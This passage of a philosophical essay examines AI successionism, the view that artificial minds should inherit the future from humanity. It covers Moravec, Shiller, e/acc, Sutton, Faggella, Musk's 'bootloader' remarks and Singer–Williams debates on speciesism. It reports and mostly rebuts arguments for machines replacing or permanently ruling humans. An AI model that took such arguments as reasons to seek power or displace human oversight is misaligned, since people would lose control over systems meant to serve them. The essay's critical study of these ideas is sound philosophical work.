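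That answers much of Rehmann's objection. "Humanity is wrecking the climate" is a vague accusation that blames a subsistence farmer along with an oil executive. But the reply works only if the people in a network differ from its machines, since nobody can put a drone on trial. Posthumanists who want accountability have to keep the boundary between people and machines.

Human rights raise the same difficulty. Braidotti admits that anti-humanists "often end up espousing humanist ideals", and that her own favourite is freedom. She values humanists' record on equality and solidarity, and says that criticising their picture of man doesn't mean rejecting humanism completely. *On Progress and Reason* argues that posthumanism needs a firmer basis for its moral claims. Ferrando, for example, declines to rank any way of thinking, including posthumanism, above the others, which leaves no ground for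 calling fascism worse. The paper proposes borrowing from the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought we can recognise and resist what is inhuman without first agreeing on an ideal human being.

Posthumanists could also base rights on vulnerability. Everyone can be hurt and needs other people, so this approach has the advantage of including newborns and people with dementia, whom theories based on reason tend to leave out. Vulnerability explains well why nobody may torture a prisoner, but not why she should have a vote. A horse is vulnerable too, and has a claim to decent treatment, but it can't use a vote. To defend political rights, posthumanists still need the humanist idea that people can direct their own lives.

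### The three cases

Critical posthumanists would welcome the speech implant for the paralysed woman. Haraway suggests that severely disabled people may know more than anyone about living closely with machines, and asks why our bodies should "end at the skin". If the device is part of the woman, it matters a great deal who owns its software. A company that could switch off her voice over an unpaid subscription would have a power over her that no seller of keyboards has. The same concern applies to the healthy office workers, and posthumanists would want the law to settle who owns the software before the company sold them any devices.

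Like humanists who accept Wynter's criticism, critical posthumanists would object to the clinic ranking embryos by a single trait. Geneticists have drawn most of their data from people of European ancestry, and predictions based on it work less well for everyone else. Braidotti's complaint about the European standard is therefore almost literally true here. These objections apply more to the ranking than to the couple's choice, since posthumanists deny that there is one natural way to have a child.

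The AI government is a harder case for critical posthumanists. Ferrando insists that nothing else should take over the primacy that humans have claimed, and a permanent AI ruler would do that. But while the scenario assumes that the AI cares about the people it would govern, a posthumanist also has to ask how it would treat animals. Human voters have allowed factory farming for decades. If the AI would end it, a posthumanist who gives no priority to human self-government has a strong reason to accept its rule, and would have to justify refusing it in light of what that would mean for the animals.

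## AI successionism: the case for letting machines inherit the future

AI successionists, who see artificial minds as humanity's rightful heirs, disagree about what should become of people. Some want machines to rule and people to survive under them, while others accept that people may die out. Critical posthumanists want humans to give up their central place and leave it empty, whereas successionists think something better could fill it.

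Successionists reach this view by different routes, and a reader can reject one without rejecting the others.

### Machines as our children

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose story about copying a brain into a computer horrified Katherine Hayles, thought of intelligent machines as our offspring. In 1987 he predicted that machines would surpass everything we know, and that we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). He developed the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). People pass on culture, from language to engineering, as well as genes. Moravec thought that culture now matters far more to how we live, and that machines could carry it on without the genes. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, then fade away like elderly parents.

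Moravec was right that an heir needn't share our genes. Adoptive parents have heirs, and a childless teacher may think of her students as heirs. But parents don't usually hope their child will replace everyone else's children. When a couple leave their house to their daughter, the neighbours keep theirs, whereas in Moravec's future, machines built by a few engineers inherit from everybody.

Even if we regard AIs as our children, whether they should inherit the future also depends on their values. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them as strangers. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He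 suggested that we at least try to give AIs integrity, as parents teach children to be honest without planning their careers.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a similar condition. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he looks for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", which he calls worthy successors. A worthy successor must be conscious and carry consciousness and value further than we can. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks we should be willing to let machines carry the flame if they could take it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine.

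This is the most careful version of successionism, because a machine that felt nothing would fail Faggella's test however clever it was. Someone could accept it and still oppose every handover that AI companies are likely to attempt. But his comparison doesn't show that humans have to disappear, since one torch can light another without going out.

The British philosopher David Roden gives a reason to doubt that anyone could apply Faggella's test in advance. In *Posthuman Life* (2015), he defines posthumans as descendants of ours, biological or artificial, that no longer depend on the network of people, institutions and tools to which humans belong. He argues that nothing we know guarantees that their minds would resemble ours, so we may be unable to understand or judge them until they exist. Roden doesn't conclude that nobody should create them, since creating or becoming them may be the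 only way to find out what they are like. But on his definition, a being becomes posthuman only when it no longer depends on us, and by then we may be unable to reverse the experiment. Engineers could learn something from weaker machines that still depend on people, but it's hard to see how they could learn enough to justify a permanent handover.

### Ten trillion happy machines

The philosopher Derek Shiller doesn't need machines to be our children. In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), he argues roughly as follows:

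1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. Before too long, we will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. We could use that ability to give them much better lives than human beings have.

Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can support these beings instead of us.

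Most people accept something like the first premise when they support cutting pollution for the sake of people born in 2200. We don't know who those people will be, and Shiller can ask why it should matter whether they are human. Bernard Williams thought it acceptable to favour our own kind, while Peter Singer regards this as a prejudice. But even if Singer is right, Shiller's conclusion doesn't follow easily.

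Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, where zero means a life no better for the person than no life at all. Engineers could create 10 trillion artificial minds, each with a welfare of 20. Assume at first that the machines don't need anything people use, and that replacing people would mean killing them before they had enjoyed any of that welfare.

| Future | Total welfare | Welfare of people alive now |
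|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Machines replace humans | 200 trillion | 0 |
| Humans and machines coexist | 200.1 trillion | 100 billion |

The three options are replacing humans with machines, coexisting with them, and carrying on as we are. Replacement is 2,000 times better than carrying on if we add up everyone's welfare, including that of machines not yet built. But it is the worst option if we count only those who already exist, because unbuilt machines lose nothing by not existing. Coexistence has the highest total welfare and leaves living people no worse off.

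Shiller could change the example so that nobody dies early and people stop having children. Those alive now could then keep their 100 billion, so counting only existing people doesn't rule out a gentle extinction. But most people care about what happens after their deaths. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many of our activities, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem much less worthwhile if we knew humanity was about to end. If he's right, the loss to us isn't small, and Shiller's first premise no longer applies.

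Shiller could also object that people would use resources that could support machine minds. If the 10 trillion minds needed everything that 10 billion people now use, each person would take the place of 1,000 minds, and keeping one person with a welfare of 10 would mean giving up a welfare of 20,000. Anyone who only adds up welfare would then have to choose replacement. But machines don't need air or farmland, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light. If the machines could live elsewhere in the solar system, they could leave the Earth to us and give up only a tiny share of what they could have. Someone who only adds up welfare would still want the machines to have the Earth as well, but anyone who gives living people even a modest right to stay would leave it to them.

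The calculation gives stranger results when we allow for doubt about whether machines can feel. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that these minds are conscious, and that they have no welfare if they aren't. Replacement then has an expected total of 2 trillion, which is still twenty times what humans have now. It beats carrying on as we are unless the chance of consciousness falls below 1 in 2,000. A person who simply multiplies would therefore accept a 99% risk of replacing everyone with machines that feel nothing, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

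The method would require the machines to make way in turn for 300 trillion minds with a welfare of 1, whose lives would be barely worth living, because total welfare would be higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion".

### Does the universe want this?

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases its case on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

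They start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter behaves when energy flows through it. England built on a theorem about how much more likely a process is to run forwards than backwards. The ratio grows exponentially with the entropy, or roughly the disorder, that the process produces, which is why a dropped egg breaks but never reassembles itself. Verdon and his co-author infer that the universe exponentially favours matter that captures more free energy, or energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, intelligence helps them do it better, and machines could do it far beyond the Earth. They therefore want to follow the "will of the universe", and feel "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the living tissue on which intelligence has depended so far.

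But the theorem concerns how hard a change is to undo, and it doesn't imply that matter will become more intelligent. A library fire also turns free energy into entropy and can't be reversed, yet it creates no intelligence.

Even if there were a trend towards intelligence, that wouldn't make it a purpose, since rivers reach the sea without trying to. The Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin also saw a direction in evolution, but he believed God had given it one. A real purpose wouldn't create a duty either. A couple might have a son because they want someone to run the farm, but he is free to choose other work. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to nourish younger living things. Nobody would find the doctor persuasive, even if he were right about how dead bodies feed other life.

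Verdon and his co-author make a better point about evolution when they write that we wouldn't exist if every ancestral species had feared being succeeded. That's true, and we can be glad we exist, but it doesn't follow that our ancestors had a duty to die out for us.

They are also right that no central planner can foresee the best uses of a new technology. To support this, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving offspring, which isn't the same as having a good life. If variety keeps a civilisation adaptable, that is a reason to have many kinds of mind, including human ones.

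They carelessly dismiss the worry that machines might be intelligent without being conscious, because they think conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and if they're wrong, the future they want to hasten could be a disaster by Faggella's standards.

### From "inevitable" to "good"

Sutton argues, without relying on thermodynamics, that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons: no government or consensus controls the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

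Patel need not have accepted all of this. Governments have restrained technologies before without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is much more tempting than those chemicals, so restraint will be harder, but not impossible. Sutton's claim about intelligence and power has better support, at least between species, as human power over chimpanzees shows. His conclusion, though, covers both a thriving society of augmented people and a world with no people in it, so even if succession is inevitable, the most important choice, between those two futures, is still open.

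In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) suggests that we can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But whether something is inevitable has no bearing on whether it's good. Everyone's death is inevitable, for example, and it's good to face it with courage, but nobody should be proud of hastening it.

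He gave Patel a better reason for pride. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things that can design other things. People have always copied intelligence by having children, he said, without understanding how it works, but we will understand the intelligence we design. That would be a great scientific achievement, but engineers can't yet explain most of what goes on inside the AI systems they train.

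Sutton says this transition looks important if we take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase for a standpoint from which no one's good counts more than anyone else's, so human lives matter as much as any others with the same capacity for good. Sutton instead uses it for a history of the universe's major events. But an event can be major without being good, like the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs.

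Sutton also thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as we want. That's a fair warning to anyone with plans for the distant future, but it applies equally to people who build a superintelligence without asking everyone else. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. Torres (2026) claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital minds to take over. Torres fiercely opposes successionism, and nobody has polled everyone on the question. But if even a tenth of people object, replacing humanity would not be voluntary and would fail Sutton's own condition.

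### Who holds the view?

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium about worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who wants a new humanism to answer the successionists, described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Afterwards, a biologist told her that people should merge with AI, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing. But preserving human writing, as libraries already do, is no substitute for the survival of people.

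Samuel calls the view highly influential. Her reporting shows that it has some well-placed supporters, but not how many. Some of the guests were transhumanists who hope to keep a version of humanity going, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

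She also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Yet he wrote in the same manifesto, as quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that people "will always be the masters of technology", a claim a successionist would reject.

The most disputed case is Elon Musk. In October 2026, he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has little left to do. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species.

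Musk was replying to a post about terminology. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had just agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence" after President Trump adopted the name in an executive order. Another user pointed out that Musk had been using the term since 2014. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes what he wrote in August of that year: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the thought without "hope" or "unfortunately", and by October 2026 he was describing how a bootloader could succeed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets this as a reworking of his old warning and describes Musk as still worried about safety.

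On 20 October that year, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that people can't expect to stay in control of minds a million times more capable than theirs. He expected superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and wanted engineers to make it curious so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping. In a December interview that Huxiu also translated, he said that people may be only a boot program, but that he sides with humanity and hopes superintelligence will protect it. He recalled falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to people.

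So Musk expects people to lose power and seems to accept it, but he wants them to survive. Marcus's reading goes further than the evidence. Ball also pointed to Musk's apparent sympathy for AI models. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, quotes him as objecting to cruelty towards "something that believes it is experiencing pain". But people can object to cruelty towards AI models without wanting them to inherit the future.

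### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism attracts people, whether or not it's true. Most people who build advanced AI want to think of themselves as good, but they have heard the argument that it could destroy us. That conflict is uncomfortable, and the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad. Believing that machines are our noble heirs removes the discomfort and lets them see their work as heroic. Kulveit thinks people assemble this belief from ideas they already hold, such as guilt about the environment, faith in progress, or the conviction that the circle of moral concern should keep expanding.

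This account is plausible for some people, and it would explain why the researcher on the hotel balcony was so cheerful. But Kulveit offers no survey or experiment showing that successionists came to their views this way. One commenter also complained that it's bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since people who warn of catastrophe also get to be heroes.

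Even if Kulveit is right about where the belief comes from, that doesn't refute it. A surgeon who earns more by operating has a motive for recommending surgery, so the patient should get a second opinion, but her appendix may still need to come out. Likewise, we should give little weight to an AI developer's feeling that machines deserve the future. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, so we have to examine its premises.

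Kulveit answers successionists directly in an appendix. He points out that they often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then rely on the bolder claim that the kinds we're likely to get, if nobody prevents them, are good. Faggella's standard supports only the modest claim. Kulveit adds that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and consider a handover then. Even someone who cares only about total welfare should agree to wait, because a century's delay would lose little welfare compared with permanently giving the future to the wrong machines.

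### The three cases

Successionists have no reason to deny the paralysed woman her speech implant. Sutton counts augmented humans among our possible heirs, so he could see the healthy office workers as early examples. Verdon and his co-author would be less impressed, since they think staying anchored to the human form is restrictive. But a worker deciding whether to buy the device needs to know if it would make her life better, and she can't learn that from the history of the universe.

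Superior understanding doesn't make anyone lord over others, as Jefferson wrote of Newton. This is an objection to any successionist who thinks the couple at the IVF clinic are wasting their time because machines will soon be cleverer than any child they could have. Shiller avoids it because he cares about how good lives are, not about intelligence. By his standard, the couple should ask which child would have the best life, which the clinic hasn't predicted. They may choose the highest-ranked embryo, but successionists haven't given them a good reason to.

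The AI government suits successionists best. By assumption, the machine is conscious, wise and kind, and nobody dies, so the machine comes close to Faggella's worthy successor. Torres describes a scenario called "AI 2040" in which people willingly hand all power to virtuous superintelligences. Roden's doubts would apply in real life, because nobody could know this much about a machine's character beforehand.

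Even if the citizens could know that a machine was wise and cared about them, they should refuse to hand over power permanently. It could advise them, or govern for a fixed term. They would sometimes ignore good advice and suffer for it, but they could still change their minds. If the machine would help them only if it could rule forever, they should wonder whether it was as kind as they had assumed.

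## Whether favouring human beings is a prejudice

Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, a word that comes from an argument about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defines it, in a passage quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He thinks this is wrong for the same reason that racism is. If he is right, citizens who reject the AI government just because it isn't human are behaving like white voters who reject a mayoral candidate just because he is black.

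### Singer's argument from equal interests

Anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. A pig has that interest and a stone doesn't. Racists give less weight to a woman's pain because of her race, although her race makes no difference to how much the pain hurts. Singer argues that species makes no difference to how much pain hurts either. Anyone who rejects racism for this reason should therefore count a pig's pain as heavily as an equal pain in a human being.

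Singer asks for equal consideration, which needn't mean equal treatment. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so it's worse to slap the baby. Singer also thinks it is usually worse to kill a human being than a mouse, because most humans are persons in the philosophical sense, beings aware of themselves as continuing over time. But he applies this test to each individual, so a newborn or a man with advanced dementia may not count as a person, while a conscious machine with plans of its own would.

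The argument draws on an older idea, Henry Sidgwick's impartial "point of view of the universe", from *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick thought a reasonable being should aim at good in general and not only at some part of it, and he counted the pleasures and pains of animals. But he left room for partiality towards oneself. He never managed to show that someone who puts her own happiness first is irrational, and he thought reason supported both principles and could not decide between them.

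### More important to us

The best-known reply to Singer is *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams points out that when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help simply because they are human, without asking what they are capable of.

Critics take putting humans first to mean that humans simply matter more than other creatures, as people believed when they thought God had put us at the centre of creation. Williams rejects that belief. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so we can be neither important nor unimportant to the universe, and that Bertrand Russell was muddled to lament how tiny we are. When we put humans first, we need only mean that they are "more important to us".

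Williams then puts the same demand for reasons to people who would replace "human" with "person". He asks why self-awareness or language should count for so much, when insects are astonishing too and our talents have no greater cosmic importance than theirs. If they answer that we value self-awareness, his reply is that we also value human beings.

This shows that people can favour humans without believing in a cosmic ranking, but Singer doesn't need one either. A lecturer's notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, include the objection that humans can also judge, from their own point of view, that they are no more important than other animals. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), which defends Williams, quotes a similar reply from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. He appeals to the badness of suffering, and people can know that a burn is bad for a dog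 without taking a cosmic point of view.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer that many utilitarians use, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He thinks that taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that he leaves out happiness, which the observer would also count. Grau answers that happiness would be little comfort to someone who truly felt all that pain, and compares this to Dostoevsky's question of whether you would build a happy world on the torture of one child.

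Singer's argument here is stronger than Williams's. A hospital manager can share out beds fairly without feeling every patient's pain, and she would probably do the job worse if she felt it. Williams is right that people would go mad if they felt equally for everyone. That is a good reason not to demand such feelings, but it doesn't show that distant pain counts for less.

### The managerial aliens

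Williams tests his view by imagining visitors from space. If they came to destroy us, we would fight them. But suppose they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. This case is similar to the AI government, except that the aliens would change the citizens as well as rule them.

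Williams expects some people to collaborate and others to resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we help a stranger because she is human. We have never had to state it, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

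In the hardest version of Williams's thought experiment, the aliens are fair and well informed, and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. If she hesitated, her reluctance might, for all she knew, be another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

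He wants us to resist, but he doesn't think loyalty excuses everything. He says that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals, and that loyal groups often lie about outsiders and attack them. He also allows that humans and aliens too different to live together could agree to stay apart. But he doesn't accept that we should consent to our own removal because a better judge has recommended it.

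Singer replied, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary, but that we should accept it if it really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu is less direct. According to Grau, he says that self-interest might justify resisting even if morality required giving way, and says elsewhere that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

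Resisting the aliens could be justified without any loyalty to our species. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, even though all six are human. Someone who believes in rights like this can apply them equally to humans, aliens and machines, and can object that the aliens may not kill innocent people to improve this part of the universe. The aliens' gentler plan would also be wrong, because no one may change people's minds without their consent. Singer, as a utilitarian, can't treat such rights as basic, but impartial people don't have to be utilitarians. So Williams is wrong if he thinks that only partiality could justify resistance.

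### Racists say it too

A white supremacist can also say that white people matter more to him. Williams has to explain why his own preference is different.

Williams observes that few racists thought "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything. When they had to justify themselves, they made up stories about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually feel that need. Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could leave out the excuses and a humanist could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. But Savulescu's reply is the one that matters for whether the preference is justified, because a racist who gave up the excuses and said only "they aren't us" would be no better.

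Williams also argues that racists had to ignore what their victims told them, whereas animals can't ask us for reasons. Humans will always have to act as their trustees. Ignoring what victims say is a distinctive feature of racism, which insults people as well as harming them. But the argument doesn't show that trustees may favour themselves, and it doesn't justify favouring humans over newcomers who can talk, such as a conscious AI that could tell us it objected. Williams accepts this in the case of the aliens, saying that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem.

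Savulescu calls species an arbitrary line, because being human is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that "human" was never a biological term in ordinary moral thought, and that we would go on treating our silicon friends as human because they share our lives. That seems right, but race is also an everyday idea with little basis in biology, and favouring one's own race is still a prejudice. Grau's point therefore doesn't show that favouring human beings isn't one.

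*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) makes the most careful attempt to distinguish loyalty to humanity from prejudice. They argue that loyalty is justified only if it responds to a relationship that is valuable in itself. Humans may have such a relationship because they share the history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. To test how much this could justify, they change Williams's fire so that you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien who is a person. They think you must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it plausible that you may choose the human. On this view, being human can break a tie between persons, but it can't outweigh what we owe to persons of any kind.

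A shared history can't be the whole answer, because white Southerners share a history too. They used their loyalty to one another to deny black people the votes, wages and safety that black people were owed as much as anyone. A mother may read to her own children and not to the neighbours' children, but she may not steal the neighbours' medicine. Racial loyalty is ugly even when it only breaks ties. A white rescuer who can save only one of two swimmers, and picks the white one because of race, adds to a long record of treating black lives as worth less.

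Humans have a record like that with pigs and hens, but not yet with aliens or conscious machines. Williams also notes that people tend to distrust group loyalty in the powerful and accept it, up to a point, in the weak. Few of us mind if speakers of a dying language prefer to hire one another. By that standard, favouring humans over a superintelligence is easier to defend than favouring them over hens.

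Favouring humans isn't necessarily a prejudice, but it becomes one when people use it as an excuse to neglect what they owe others. Grau would probably agree about animals, since he both defends the moral importance of being human and finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

### Would a wiser mind know better?

Part of this dispute concerns what moral claims are about. Moral realists think some of them are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. People were wrong about slavery for thousands of years, and on this view they were missing a truth. A mind much better than ours might see truths that we are missing now, perhaps including whether we should make way for something like Faggella's worthy successor.

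In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that realists can't explain why anyone should trust their moral beliefs. Evolution has deeply shaped what we value. We think we should look after our children, for example, partly because ancestors who felt that way left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, Street says, males might think they ought to kill other males' young. If evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our moral beliefs were true. If realists say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, their explanation is worse than the biologists', since caring for children helps them survive whether or not there is any moral truth about it.

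Street concludes that values depend on valuers. On this constructivist view, what a woman has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, once she has thought them through and got the facts right. Nothing is then simply an improvement. It is an improvement by somebody's standards, and a machine that judged the world better without us would be reporting its own. Williams would have found this congenial. According to a review in *Standpoint*, he argued that Thomas Nagel, who believes in objective moral truths, can't account for the fact that most people in history haven't accepted the ones Nagel believes in. (Shannon Vallor, who thinks morality is rooted in a form of life, gives another reason to doubt that a machine could simply look up the answer for us.)

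Neither theory settles whether we may favour humans. W. D. Ross was a firm realist, and in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he argued that utilitarians overlook people's special duties to their children, friends and fellow citizens. If he was right, a wiser mind would know about those duties too, and might tell us to look after one another. Grau similarly argues against Savulescu that there could be objective reasons for humans to care about humanity. A realist also has to explain how we would recognise a moral discovery that we couldn't follow. A mediocre mathematician can check a great one's proof line by line, but if a machine announced that we ought to die out, we would have no comparable way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or malfunctioned.

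Constructivists can be as impartial as anyone. For someone who values happiness most, wherever it occurs, Derek Shiller's plan to replace us with happier machines may well be an improvement by their own standards. Constructivists also couldn't say that a hostile superintelligence was making a mistake. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torture above everything, would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would have reason to stop him.

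Singer's own career supports this, since he opposed speciesism both before and after he became a moral realist. When he wrote *Animal Liberation*, he followed R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements are prescriptions we must be willing to apply to everyone, not reports of objective truths. By 2014, when Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, he had come to believe that there are objective moral truths.

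In that book they argue that we would have evolved to favour our families and groups whether or not we should, so we shouldn't trust the feeling that we should. Evolution doesn't explain our belief in universal benevolence, they say, so the same argument doesn't count against it. Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that evolution also explains why we think pain is bad. If we give up that belief too, universal benevolence no longer gives us a reason to prevent pain.

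### Fear of strangers

Writers on AI have revived the argument. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) says he can imagine futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. He would side with Page if conscious robots with hopes, art and political squabbles settled the galaxy and remembered us fondly, while humans stayed on Earth or dwindled because they preferred robot lovers. He would side with Musk if a machine that feels nothing killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips.

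Alexander could accept successors who were conscious, were separate individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy, but something would still bother him. He thinks even Page would want us to win if an alien fleet were coming to kill us and take the Earth. He compares this to a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out her people, and says she wasn't a racist. He concludes that everyone has rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who meant to violate them wouldn't be as superior as they thought.

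This answers the fleet example well without favouring humans, because aliens would have the same rights against us. But it covers only replacement by force. If people slowly stopped having children because they preferred robots, nobody's rights would be violated, and anyone who still thought it a great loss would have to explain why. Williams's appeal to loyalty could help, as could G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist.

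The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI are "othering" it, and that they fear future machines more than future humans simply because they favour their own group. He expects AIs to resemble us because engineers will design them for human jobs, and he expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours even without AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that fear isn't always prejudice, since it makes sense to worry when someone who likes murdering people gets power. He also doubts that a machine which fits into our economy will share our values.

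Carlsmith is uncomfortable with Hanson's point that people who want to control the values of AIs so that the future goes well have the same reason to control the values of their great-grandchildren. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't do this to us. Carlsmith answers that our being glad proves little, because almost anyone, including future torturers, would be glad to have the values they ended up with. It would be better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything. Aristotle might be, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong.

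In another essay in the same series, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates the fear that AI might kill us and take what we have from the fear that its values might shape the future instead of ours. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A liberal society tolerates them, as it tolerates stamp collectors. He then supposes that they are so clever and hard-working that they honestly come to own most of everything. Everyone else has a secure and ample home, but most of the galaxy's resources go into paperclips.

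Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. Still, if some humans love paperclips and haven't attacked anybody, the rest of us may compete with them for unclaimed resources, but we may not treat them as invaders. If we seized their property, we would become the aggressors. Since these paperclip lovers are human, species can't make the difference.

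He applies this to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a very powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. If conscious AIs already lived among us, Carlsmith thinks it would be speciesist to leave out their wishes just because they weren't human. We could instead leave them out because their values would make the future worse by our standards, but that reason would also exclude many humans, and the programmers might end up consulting only themselves.

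### Preference, exclusion and domination

If conscious AIs lived among us, favouring human beings could mean preferring humans to AIs, excluding AIs, or ruling over AIs. Each of these would need a different justification.

Preference is the easiest way of favouring human beings to defend. A woman who leaves her money to a children's hospital instead of a fund for machines that feel lonely doesn't wrong the machines, just as someone who gives to her home town doesn't wrong people in other towns. Pugh and colleagues rightly add the condition that we first meet the stricter duties we owe to persons who aren't human.

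Some exclusion is also fair. Countries don't let tourists vote, though they owe tourists a fair trial. But if AIs worked under our laws indefinitely, they would be more like permanent residents with no say, and keeping them out of politics would be harder to justify. If a program could copy itself a million times before an election, giving each copy a vote would let it decide the result. That is a reason to limit its votes, but it would apply equally to a human who could do the same. People may also decide not to build conscious AIs, which excludes nobody.

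Partiality towards human beings can't justify domination. Like most people, Carlsmith accepts owning a laptop but not owning a slave. He would even extend some respect to sophisticated AIs that may not be conscious, since we understand consciousness so poorly. Mustafa Suleyman demands that AI remain subordinate forever, which is reasonable for a tool but would be indefensible if the AI were a person. We may still confine a conscious machine that might be dangerous, as we quarantine people with an infectious disease, but only while there is evidence of danger and with as little harm as possible.

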